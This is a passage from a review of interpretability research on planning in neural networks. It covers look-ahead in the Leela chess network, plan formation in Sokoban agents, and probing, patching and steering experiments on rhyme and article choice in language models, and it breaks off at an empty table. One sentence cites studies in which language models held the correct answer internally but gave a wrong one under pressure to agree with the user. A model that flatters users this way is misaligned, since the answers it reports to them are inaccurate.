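Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the decision. An attention head in layer 12, L12H12, often copies information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. When they set the single attention weight linking those two squares to zero, out of about 1.5 million weights in the network, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles. This was a bigger effect than removing the head's other 4,095 weights together. Other heads follow the way particular pieces move. When they stopped the heads matching the moved piece from carrying information out of the third move's destination, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the longer puzzles. This suggests that Leela uses these heads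 to compute what the piece would do once it got there.

A probe identified the destination of the third move with 92 per cent accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15 per cent on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe was not solving the puzzles by itself.

The patching and the cut attention weight make this result much stronger than one from probes alone. But the researchers kept only 2.5 per cent of the puzzles they started with, and the puzzles were unusually tactical, so the results don't show how often Leela looks ahead in an ordinary game. The effects were also weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the first move. Patching the opponent's move had little effect, which is odd because looking ahead has to take that move into account, although the reply may have been too obvious to matter. Jenner and colleagues followed one line of play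 in each puzzle, so they could not say whether Leela compares several.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, examined that last point using 609 positions in which Leela was split about evenly between two good moves. Patching the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other, so how strongly it favored each first move depended partly on later moves in the same line. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, though the probe's accuracy for the seventh was low. Head L12H12 responded to similar patterns of squares at moves one to three and three to five, which looks more like a reusable procedure than a separate rule for each distance. But the network relied on different heads depending on whether checkmate was near. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't determine whether this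 is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

### Finding the right move and playing another

Even when a network looks ahead, it may not act on the result. Sandmann and colleagues converted Leela's activations after each layer into a choice of move, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the winning move but the final output was a different move. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, and in nearly half of them the winning line ended in checkmate.

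The look-ahead machinery was working in these positions. The third move's destination still mattered causally, and probes identified the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles. In one mate-in-two puzzle, zeroing the single weight in L12H12 cut the probability of the correct move from 5.8 to 1.0 per cent. The network played a different move even though it had most of what it needed to win.

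In 87.3 per cent of the forgotten puzzles the solution involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3 per cent the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers favour safe play, which is a good policy in most games. They steered the activations in layer 13 to put less weight on the opponent's threats, and the network then solved 71.7 per cent of the forgotten puzzles. With the same change, the network solved 519 more puzzles in a general set of 10,000 but failed 129 that it had previously solved. The steering shows that a bias towards safe play can cause the override, but the researchers did not find the mechanism that implements it, and they ran the causal tests on only one network.

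They also checked whether the training objective was the cause by running Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles. The search gave the correct move 93.1 per cent of its visits on average. If these positions had come up in training, the network would have learned to play the solution. The preference for quiet moves probably came from more typical positions and carried over to these.

### Plans in networks that play Sokoban

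Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. "Model-free" means that the designers gave the network no world model or search procedure, and it learned from rewards alone. The network is recurrent, which means it keeps an internal state from one step to the next. It updates that state three times before each action, and each update is called a tick.

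Bush and colleagues guessed that a plan would consist of small pieces attached to squares. For each square, they trained probes to predict from which direction the player would next step onto it, if ever, and in which direction the player would next push a box off it. The probes did far better than similar probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could also watch the routes develop, some forward from a box and others backward from a target, with several growing at once. In some levels, the network began with an obvious but blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. The researchers take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, though their evidence for this is individual examples.

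The researchers then edited the network's plans. They built levels with a short and a long route to the same end, where the network normally takes the short one. They added the direction their probe had learned for "never" to the squares of the short route, and the direction for entering the long route at its start. The network had to fill in the rest of the long route itself. When they edited the player's path, the network took the long route and solved the level in 90 to 99 per cent of attempts, depending on the layer, compared with 28 to 34 per cent for random directions of the same size. Redirecting a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of attempts, compared with 4 to 32 per cent for random directions.

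Bush and colleagues found that the network's plans improved with extra time. They made the network stand still for five steps at the start of a level, which gave it 15 more ticks without new information. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched the network's later behaviour. The researchers also compared copies of the network saved at different points in training. The copies that gained most from thinking time tended to be those whose plans the probes could decode best.

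In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, taking extra time without being forced to, while its plan improves. They show that training rewards this. The network's plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also got the trained network to work on much larger levels than those it was trained on.

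*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, partly explains how the plan forms and gives the most explicit account of a learned planning procedure in any of these studies. The network stores future pushes in "path channels", each of which stands for one direction. A high value at a square means that a box there will go that way. The weights connecting these channels encode how each action changes a position, so they form part of a learned world model. They extend a path forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Negative values can also spread back along a path and erase its last few steps so another route can form, which is a kind of backtracking.

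### Compressed search or computed look-ahead

The chess networks may have learned only which moves a search tends to favour, much as a strong player sees a good move at a glance. MuZero's play after its search was cut to one simulation could be explained the same way. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, describes the network of Ruoss and colleagues as a distilled search algorithm. On this view, the planning took place before the game started, and the network stores the results.

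Here too, strong play can't show whether a network is planning or completing patterns. Monroe and the Leela team report that their network found a famous long king march played by the grandmaster Nigel Short, and they call this long-term planning. In another position, it advances a pawn to trap a rook, but not if one of the opponent's pawns is missing. A network that calculated the consequences would behave this way, but so would one that had learned sufficiently detailed patterns for recognising when a rook is in danger. Good performance on new positions rules out memorisation of those positions but not the use of learned patterns, which also apply to new positions.

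The two readings disagree about what happens between seeing a position and choosing a move. If a network goes straight from the look of a position to a move, it doesn't need to represent the later moves of that line, and damaging such a representation shouldn't change its choice. In Leela, this damage does change the choice. The compressed-search reading can be stretched to explain this if Leela recognises whole tactical patterns that include the later squares, and Cruz's cautious conclusion is compatible with that. But a recogniser that combines a move with the specific moves that would follow it, and weighs one such line against another, is already doing much of what people mean by looking ahead.

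The Sokoban network is harder to explain as pattern completion, and the evidence that it computes its plans by looking ahead is strong. No search program supplied its training targets, so its plans can't be compressed copies of another program's search. The plans also grow step by step along possible routes and improve while the board stays the same, whereas a stored answer would be ready at once. A network that took time to settle on a familiar pattern might improve too, but that wouldn't explain why this network's weights encode the effects of individual moves.

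A single network can also both plan and complete patterns. In the forgotten puzzles, Leela computes a line of moves, but a learned preference overrides it. Training on the results of search may have taught it both the calculation and the preference. Cruz proposes a sharper test using chess with slightly different rules, where stored responses should fail. But a network that calculates with fixed, learned piece movements would also fail at first, so the test would have to change something the network can read from its input.

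### How far the results apply to language models

The Leela results show that a transformer can learn to use later steps of a solution within a single forward pass. The network has about as many parameters as the smallest version of GPT-2, so this ability doesn't require a very large network. Jenner and colleagues say they can't draw immediate conclusions about language models from their findings, and there are good reasons to agree.

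A chess network receives the complete state of the game, and the rules determine exactly what each move does. A language model has to infer the situation from text, without fixed rules for what follows from a sentence. Each puzzle has a clear goal, winning, and a known solution, but a prompt rarely has one correct continuation, so researchers often can't say in advance which plan to look for. Leela learned from searches through future positions and the Sokoban network from rewards for completed levels, while pretraining on text teaches a model about consequences less directly. Information can also pass in both directions between any two squares in Leela, but a language model's activations at one word can't use information from later words.

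The experimental methods transfer better to language models. Researchers can use a weaker model to find prompts that can't be answered from simple cues, compare a probe with one trained on a random network, and then test whether the information the probe reads affects the output. The forgotten puzzles also have a parallel in language models. Sandmann and colleagues cite studies in which models had the correct answer in intermediate layers but gave a wrong one after misleading examples or under pressure to agree with the user. A model's activations may therefore contain a plan even when its output shows no sign of one.

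The distance to the goal is harder to handle. In chess, a researcher can choose to look for the third move, but in a text the next fixed point may be three words away or thirty. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier work for assuming a fixed distance, and describe a method that searches for later tokens at any distance. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Given the line about the carrot, the model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and they found no plan for the rhyme. On programming problems, the same model planned some tokens and improvised others, sometimes switching between the two from one token to the next.

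## Reading future text from a language model's activations

In a chess puzzle, researchers know which later move to look for. With text, they can let the model finish its answer and then check whether they could have predicted that text from its earlier activations. This test for planning in a language model takes the least effort, but its results are also the easiest to over-interpret, because text can be predictable for many reasons other than a plan.

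### How to run the test

A probe for the coming rhyme needs several thousand activations from line breaks, each labelled with the word that the model itself went on to use at the end of the next line. Researchers train the probe on most of these pairs and measure its accuracy on the rest. If $h_T^l$ is the activation at position $T$ in layer $l$, the probe $f$ learns to make

$$f(h_T^{l})\approx x_{T+k}\qquad\text{or}\qquad f(h_T^{l})\approx g(y),$$

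where $x_{T+k}$ is the token $k$ steps later and $g(y)$ is an attribute of the whole response $y$, such as its length. Researchers usually repeat this for every layer and for several distances.

A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. If a quarter of the lines end in "night", a probe that always predicts "night" is right a quarter of the time, so a useful probe has to beat the most frequent answer. It should also beat a predictor that uses only the text. The simplest such predictor is a bigram table, which lists the words that usually follow each word. A harder one to beat is the same kind of probe trained on the prompt's words, or on the vectors the network looks up for them before its first layer. If a probe trained on later activations does no better than this, it may only be recovering information already contained in the prompt.

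This comparison can show only whether the activations make the answer easier to read than the prompt does. If the sampling program always takes the most probable token, the prompt and the weights determine every later word. The activations then hold no information about the answer that the prompt lacks, and a large enough probe could predict the answer from the prompt by repeating the model's computation. Researchers therefore keep their probes small.

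A small probe can still compute future text that the model hasn't yet computed. In Hanna and Ameisen's example, a model only ever writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, and it has to represent the number it has just written. If that number is 4, a probe can predict the token three steps ahead by adding 6, even though the model hasn't yet computed the 10. A probe could extend the many stock phrases and regular patterns in ordinary text in the same way.

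### Several tokens from one activation

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an early study, tested GPT-J-6B, an open model from 2021 with six billion parameters. The model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". At the word "in", it only has to predict "New", and the researchers tested whether "York" could also be read from its activations there.

Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, predicted the token after next about 25 per cent of the time at a middle layer, compared with 20.1 per cent for a bigram table. Pal and colleagues did much better by inserting the activation into a second run of GPT-J, at the end of an unrelated prompt, and reading the output. With a prompt of ten artificial vectors tuned for the purpose, the second run produced the original token more than 48 per cent of the time. The method worked best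 on activations from the middle layers, whereas the immediate next token was easiest to read at the last layer. The method's predictions were right 95 per cent of the time when the model was at least 90 per cent confident, and 26 per cent of the time when its confidence was below 30 per cent.

The 48 per cent figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Pal and colleagues drew their examples only from places where GPT-J had predicted the next token of the original text correctly, so the text was unusually predictable. The second run also had the intervening tokens in its input, and "New" by itself makes "York" likely. But multi-token names don't explain the result, since accuracy on them was slightly lower than average, at 44 per cent.

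Pal and colleagues don't call any of this planning, and their examples suggest why. After "Marty McFly from", the later layers' activations already indicate "Back to the Future". The model has identified a film character and retrieved the film's title, which will take several tokens to write, but it doesn't have to change any words before the title to make it fit.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

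There are two ways training could produce activations that predict later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tried to distinguish them in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* In pre-caching, the model computes information that is useful only for later tokens. With breadcrumbs, it computes information that helps with the current token and happens to help with later ones too.

Their method changes how the model learns. Let $\ell_j$ be the prediction error at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the weights as the model uses them at position $i$. All positions share the same weights, so training adds up the corrections from every pair of positions:

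$$\nabla\ell=\sum_i\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_i+\sum_{i<j}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j .$$

The first sum improves each position's own prediction. The second changes the computation at an earlier position to reduce an error at a later one, which rewards pre-caching. Wu and colleagues remove the second sum, which they call myopic training. Later positions can still read the earlier activations through attention, but errors at later positions no longer affect how those activations are trained. If a myopic model performs much worse than an ordinary one, the ordinary one was relying on pre-caching.

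They first tried this on an artificial task that demands preparation. A two-layer transformer reads a series of random numbers $x_n$ and usually has to repeat the current one. With probability $p$, it instead has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for such a small network, so it is easier to compute each sine when its number arrives, before the value is needed. With $p=0.01$, about 90 per cent of these values are never needed, yet the ordinary model learned to store them. Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model and 1.26 for always answering zero. A linear probe found $\sin(10x_n)$ in the ordinary model's first layer. The probe can't have calculated the sine itself, because $x_n$ and $\sin(10x_n)$ have almost no linear correlation, so this test avoids the problem with the counting example.

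Pre-caching mattered much less on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained a model with the smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) and measured its average prediction error.

| Training of the GPT-2 model | Prediction error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of seeing earlier text. The researchers also gave a second model the ordinary model's earlier activations and trained it only on the immediate prediction. This second model improved on the ordinary model by 0.02, so preparing for later tokens reduced the ordinary model's accuracy on the immediate prediction very little. The researchers concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

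The gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with size in the Pythia models, which ranged from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. This comparison is less reliable than the GPT-2 one because Wu and colleagues started from models that had already gone through ordinary training. Even the largest Pythia model they used is small by current standards, and the trend suggests that larger models pre-cache more, so the GPT-2 result is a poor guide to present systems.

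Pre-caching also differs from planning. The sine network prepares values for later but doesn't choose any output because of them. A model can also plan without pre-caching. An early representation of "accountant" helps a model choose "an" over "a" for the current token, so myopic training would reward it too. A small gap is therefore evidence against hidden preparation for later tokens, but not against backward planning.

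### Attributes of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied whole responses rather than single tokens. They trained small probes to predict six attributes of a response from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, along with the pretrained version of each. The probes could predict all six attributes, but each result has a possible explanation that doesn't involve planning.

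| What the probe predicted | What the model had to do | Explanation without a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | Follow an instruction or answer a question | The type of request suggests a length |
| Number of reasoning steps | Solve a maths problem step by step | Harder problems need more steps |
| Animal in a story | Add a sentence with a new animal | The opening makes some animals likelier |
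| Multiple-choice answer | Explain briefly, then choose | The question already points to an answer |
| Whether the chosen answer is correct | Analyse a hard question, then choose | Some questions are harder than others |
| Whether its verdict on a claim is correct | Discuss the claim, then agree or disagree | Some claims are better known |

Dong and colleagues compared the classification probes with random guessing, which doesn't rule out the explanations in the last column. Probes trained on one dataset still worked on another, but they could have been detecting difficulty, since harder maths problems need more steps in any dataset. The differences between layers are better evidence. Response length and the number of reasoning steps were hard to read in the early layers and easiest in the middle ones, so the network had computed something that wasn't obvious from the words of the prompt.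 That could be an intended length or an estimate of the problem's difficulty.

When asked to estimate the length of their answers in advance, the chat models were much less accurate than the probe, and the pretrained models' estimates had almost no correlation with the true lengths. Within each model family, probes predicted length and animals better in larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

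Dong and colleagues also applied their probes partway through the responses. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They suggest that models outline a response, then write locally, then return to the outline. But they had trained these probes on activations from the end of the prompt, so the fall may only mean that activations in the middle of a sentence have a different format.

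The story task is the most interesting of the six, because the opening sentence seldom determines the animal. Hanna and Ameisen repeated it in an appendix, with Llama-3-8B from the original study and the Qwen-3 family. Their probes did well on some models. For Llama-3-8B, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that penalises both misses and false alarms, was between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first, with four possible animals. They then tested whether the model used the information the probes had detected. They took two prompts that led to different animals and replaced the activations in every layer at the last position of one prompt with those from the other. If those activations determined the animal, the story should contain the other prompt's animal.

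This happened in fewer than 10 per cent of cases for every model they tested this way. In more than 70 per cent, the animal didn't change. In one story, "a small, curious fox" darted into a garage. Hanna and Ameisen point out that many animals could be small and curious, so the words before "fox" don't point to a fox in particular. The simplest explanation is that the model chose the animal when it had to name it, based on the opening sentence, which the patch had left unchanged. The probe could have predicted the choice because the opening sentence influenced both the activations and the animal.

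This is strong evidence against treating the animal probe as a plan detector, but it has limits. A plan spread over several positions of the prompt would survive a change to the last position. The patch also had more effect on Llama-3-8B, the only model both studies tested, than on the Qwen models, and Hanna and Ameisen did not retest the other five attributes. Dong and colleagues had written that further work was needed to determine whether and how these representations influence the response.

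Decoding whole paragraphs raises the same issue. In *Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations*, Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues studied the token for the blank line between paragraphs. They patched its activations into another run and found that this transferred a good deal of information about the following paragraph. Pochinkov's later work, *ParaScopes* (2025), tries to reconstruct the coming paragraph from the residual stream. It defines a "residual stream decoder" as any method that reconstructs future content from present activations better than chance, and it sets aside whether models "truly" plan. A probe on the counting model would meet this definition. Beating chance is also easy for paragraphs. If a user asks for the advantages of a policy and then its disadvantages, the topic of the second paragraph is already predictable when the first one ends.

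### How far ahead, and how many alternatives

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, criticise probes for mixing what the model represents with what the probe has learned. They instead trained networks to compress blocks of activations into one of a limited number of codes, without giving them anything to predict. One code, $A$, summarises the model's processing of the prompt. Another, $B$, summarises the last-layer activation from which the model picks a particular later token. They then counted how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculated the mutual information:

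$$I(A;B)=\sum_{a,b}p(a,b)\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}.$$

Mutual information is zero if the codes are independent, and it grows the more you can infer about one code from the other. Its value also depends on the number of codes, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues compare only values from the same experiment. They also state that mutual information does not directly measure planning.

They trained small transformers on two artificial tasks. In one, the model continued sentences from an invented grammar with mostly local rules. The prompt code contained the most information about the first new token, and the mutual information was about a fifth as high ten tokens later. In the other, the prompt listed the connections of a network of numbered points in random order, and the model had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. On paths of four points, the prompt code contained more information about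 the second intermediate point than about the first, even though the model writes the first one earlier.

A person solving such a puzzle might also start from the goal and work back, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model does something similar. They also mention the possibility that the listed connections leave less uncertainty about the later point, because only a few points connect directly to the goal. Either way, how far ahead the activations are informative depends on the task, so a horizon measured on one kind of text can't be applied to another.

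The researchers also used the path task to look for alternatives the model did not use. Each problem had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. For problems the model solved, they divided the amount of information the prompt code held about the unused correct path by the amount it held about the decoy. They compared models trained on the next token with models trained to predict several tokens at once.

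| Path length and training | Unused path compared with decoy | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points, next token | 7.60 | 92% |
| 4 points, several tokens | 6.29 | 88% |
| 6 points, next token | 1.45 | 60% |
| 6 points, several tokens | 1.82 | 85% |

All the ratios are above one, so the models' processing distinguished a usable path from a useless one even when the models then wrote a different path. This is stronger evidence than a probe beating random guessing, because the decoy acts as a control. It still doesn't show that the models compared the two correct paths, because a model that marked every point between the start and the goal would also produce ratios above one. Cruz's chess experiments gave stronger evidence of such a comparison, because changing a later move in one line of play affected how strongly the network favoured the other. Predicting several tokens at once, which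 one might expect to encourage planning, made no consistent difference.

### What a high or a low score supports

A high score is evidence that the activations at a position carry information about later text that a simple probe can read. If the probe also beats one trained on the visible text, the network has computed something that is not apparent from the text itself. This information can be useful even if the model has no plan. Dong and colleagues suggest that developers could use such probes to allocate computing time according to the expected length of an answer, or to stop a response that is likely to be wrong.

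A model doesn't necessarily use the information that a probe can read from its activations. *Where's the Plan?* found that probes could read the coming rhyme in all three model families it tested, but only one model, Gemma-3-27B, causally relied on that information.

A low score supports even less, since the probe may be too weak. Pal and colleagues' tuned prompt was right almost twice as often as their linear probes, though both read the same activations. Researchers may also have looked at the wrong position or the wrong distance. A low score is stronger evidence if the same probe succeeds on a property that the model is known to represent, and if more powerful probes at other layers and positions also fail. A thorough search that finds no trace of the later word is evidence against forward planning. If the search finds one, researchers know which activations to change next.

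## Changing a suspected plan and observing the text

Suppose a probe can read "rabbit" from a model's activations at the line break after "grab it". To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and have the model write the line again:

1. They let the model write the line normally and look for an early representation of its last word.
2. They suppress this representation, or replace it with one for another word, and leave the prompt as it was.
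3. They let the model write the line again.
4. They check whether the last word has changed, and whether the words before it have changed to suit the new one.

If the last word changes but the words before it don't lead up to the new one, the model has met the condition for forward planning but not for backward planning. Researchers also need a control, such as an equally large change to a random part of the activations, because almost any strong disturbance will alter the text.

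Lindsey and colleagues ran this experiment on the carrot couplet in Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The comparison also disappeared, which makes sense because a line about a man's hunger needs something like a comparison to end on "rabbit". When they injected "green", the model wrote "green" instead of a rhyme.

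*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) cites the overall figures from that study. Across 25 poems, the injected word appeared in the new line 70 per cent of the time. The change worked only at the line break. But the researchers found representations of a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the experiment on the same model because its weights are not public, so later researchers turned to open models.

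### Isolating one word in the activations

The activations at a line break encode many things at once, so researchers who want to remove only "rabbit" need a way to separate it from the rest. Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders for this. A transcoder is a separately trained network that imitates one of the model's feed-forward blocks. It takes the vector $h$ that enters the block, turns it into a much longer list $z$ in which almost every entry is zero, and reconstructs the block's output from the few entries that remain:

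$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}h+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \text{output}\approx W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Each entry of $z$ is called a feature. Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders with 163,840 features per layer. Training keeps the number of active features low, which is meant to make each one represent a single concept. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more probable. To suppress "rabbit", they set the "rabbit" feature to zero or a negative value and add the resulting change in the transcoder's output to the real block's output.

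A feature circuit is a map of how features influenced one another on a particular input. Each arrow shows how much one feature directly raised another, and the arrows lead from the words of the prompt to the output token. To make these amounts exact, researchers hold the attention weights at the values they had on that input. The map can therefore show what information attention carried from one position to another, but not why the model attended to the first position.

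Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features can contribute to several later layers at once. Training a set of them takes days on a powerful graphics processor even for a model of modest size, according to *What's the plan?* by Maar and colleagues. Several of the studies below use methods that need less computation, and some of the disagreements between their findings come from this choice.

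### Choosing between "a" and "an"

The clearest evidence of planning in an open model comes from a very short plan. "Someone who handles financial records is" should continue with "an accountant", but the article comes before the noun it depends on. Suppose, for illustration, that the noun will be "accountant" with probability 0.7 and "bookkeeper" with probability 0.3. The next token should then be "an" with probability 0.7 and "a" with probability 0.3. A model that did not account for the coming noun would nearly always predict "a", because "a" is much more common in English.

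Hanna and Ameisen wrote 458 descriptions of this kind, 353 requiring "a" and 105 requiring "an". They tested Qwen-3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and began each prompt with a completed example such as "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist." When the answer was "a", every model was correct more than 80 per cent of the time. When the answer was "an", the models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always produced "a", and only those with 14 billion or more were reliably correct.

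When the researchers supplied the correct article, even the small models produced the expected noun more often than not. On a similar task, with prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the small models continued with phrases like "are 1 dog", which has the right number but the wrong verb.

In the 14-billion-parameter model, the feature circuit for the accountant sentence shows how the noun influences the article. At the word "is", features for accountants and accounting are already active. They activate features that make tokens beginning with "acc" more probable, and these lead to features that make "an" more probable, which the model then outputs.

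To test this account, Hanna and Ameisen took sentences that each model had completed correctly and set the features for the planned noun to zero, which lowered the probability of "an". When they multiplied the same features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong, the probability rose sharply. This also worked in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which seem to have the same mechanism in a weaker form. When those models failed, far fewer features for the noun were active than when they succeeded. Zeroing random features occasionally did some harm, but amplifying random features never helped.

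The feature for "accountant" might raise "an" directly, just because the two words' vectors happen to be similar, without any computation that fits the article to the noun. To test this simpler explanation, the researchers repeated the changes while holding all other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect. Suppressing the noun now did less damage, and amplifying it hurt as often as it helped, so much of the original effect must pass through the intermediate features. Hanna and Ameisen also address the objection that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and so isn't planning. They reply that models also plan the verb in "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1 dog left" is hard to see as one word.

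Neither change had much effect on sentences that required "a". The model outputs "a" by default, so it doesn't need the noun to choose the article. The same model, completing the same kind of sentence, therefore relies on a plan for "an accountant" and apparently not for "a biologist". The skill didn't carry over to Spanish. Given a description of an octopus, the model should output "el pulpo", with the article that fits the noun's gender. The models never produced the feminine "la" in more than 60 per cent of the cases that required it. Few features for the planned noun were active, and changing them had little effect. The Qwen-3 models seem to have learned one useful case of fitting an article to a later noun, rather than a general procedure.

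Maar and colleagues tested the same choice in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and got a positive result in all of them. They used pairs of nouns such as "elephant" and "whale", with questions that strongly suggested one of the two. To find a steering direction, they subtracted the average activations at the question mark for one noun from those for the other. Steering from "elephant" towards "whale" made the models produce "an" less often and "a" more often, before they had produced the noun.

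This doesn't contradict the failure of the small Qwen-3 models, because the two studies measured different things. Hanna and Ameisen counted a success only if the model's preferred next token was the correct article. Maar and colleagues looked for any shift in how often models used each article. Their prompts also contained one example with "a" and one with "an", and they kept only questions that at least two of three small models could answer. The coming noun may influence a small model, but not enough to overcome its tendency to produce "a".

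### Whether the second line prepares for its rhyme

An article comes immediately or almost immediately before its noun, whereas a rhyme can be six or more tokens away. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models 985 opening lines of couplets on 43 topics. A larger Qwen model had written the lines so that the test wouldn't depend on memorised poems. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time, or 80 per cent counting words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

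One opening was "Fury burns where calm once stayed", which the model followed with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". According to the feature circuit, the model began the second line with little planning. About halfway through, features that signal the approaching end of a line of verse became active. They directed attention to the end of the first line, where features for the sound "-ayed" were active. Attention copied these into the second line, where they eventually produced "laid". When the researchers amplified the end-of-line signal near the start of the second line, most of the models produced a rhyme more than two words too early. Sometimes they produced several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray".

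This resembles the account in which the model improvises more than the one Lindsey and colleagues gave of Claude. The sound is available from the beginning, but the model mostly retrieves it shortly before it has to write the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen then suppressed the features for the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and amplified those from a random couplet with a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, so forward planning was present. The words leading up to the rhyme often changed too. To test whether they had changed to suit the new rhyme, the researchers removed the last word from both the original line and the changed line, and had the model complete each while they kept pushing it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both, whereas words that prepared for the rhyme should have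 made it easier to reach.

The models showed some signs of planning over shorter distances. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active before the word was due, often when the word belonged to a set phrase. For example, a "night" feature could be active before "in the night". When the researchers added such features to the opening of a children's story, the larger models sometimes wrote the whole phrase, but few outputs made sense, contained the word and led up to it.

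Maar and colleagues reached a much more positive conclusion about couplets. They used ten rhyme families, with 85 opening lines per family to find steering directions and 20 to test them. They changed the activations at a single token of the opening line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B followed "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steering towards "-ight" gave "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where the words before "light" clearly suit it.

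To measure this preparation, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply an ending. The remaining text, "And stood for years, enduring every", no longer includes "brick", the word the line is supposed to rhyme with. If the model still tends to write "trick", the remaining words must make that ending more likely. In every model, the endings belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance. Lines written under steering produced endings in their new rhyme family about as reliably as ordinary lines did in theirs. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is a "universal mechanism", present in models from one billion parameters upwards.

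Their test is good evidence that changing the rhyme changes the words before it, but it is less clear that those words change for the sake of the rhyme. Many "-ight" words have related meanings, such as "light", "night" and "bright", so a direction that pushes a model towards the sound may also push it towards imagery of light. "Bathed in a golden" could then come from the imagery alone, and "light" would follow because it fits. The researchers varied the words within each family, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it for families whose words have similar meanings. It is harder to explain in this way why steering a line from the sound of "brick" towards "-ain" changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain", since "sun and" leads to "rain" in particular, not to other "-ain" words.

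Nainani and colleagues set the strictest standard. They count a feature as a plan only if it makes the later word more probable and if suppressing it changes the next token, changes at least one token between that token and the later word, and makes the later word disappear. They tested Gemma-2-2B on the carrot couplet, checking each token of "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed. Features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last step. Some features in the circuit at that step responded to sounds and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The model apparently combined the rhyme with the theme only when choosing the word.

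The same model did plan some tokens of computer code by this standard. One of 60 programming problems required it to sort a list by the second element of each entry, which Python writes as "x[1]" because it counts from zero. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this instruction. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test. A comma there is useful only if something follows it, so the model appears to have made a short plan.

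Another of their examples is less convincing. The model had to compute a tetrahedral number, and its correct formula contained the factor (n+2). The researchers traced the plan for "2" back to a feature in the network's first layer at the word "find" in the prompt. If "find" introduced the problem, as in "find the n-th tetrahedral number", the network hadn't yet read which number it had to compute. Suppressing the feature made the model abandon the formula, but a feature that promotes a token as common as "2" may affect many computations without being a plan for this one.

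### Where the model holds the rhyme

Information about the rhyme is expected at the last word of the opening line, because even a model that doesn't plan ahead must draw on a line ending in "fright" to rhyme it with "night" later. Finding that information at the line break is more interesting, because the model must have moved it there from the word. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore patched the two positions separately in 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. For example, they took activations from a prompt whose first line ended in "fear" and inserted them into one whose first line ended in "fright".

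Their probes had suggested that many models hold the rhyme at the line break. In the Gemma-3 models, probes predicted the rhyme better there than at the first word of the next line. The gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest. The largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models showed a gap as well. Patching gave a different result:

| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
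|---|---|---|
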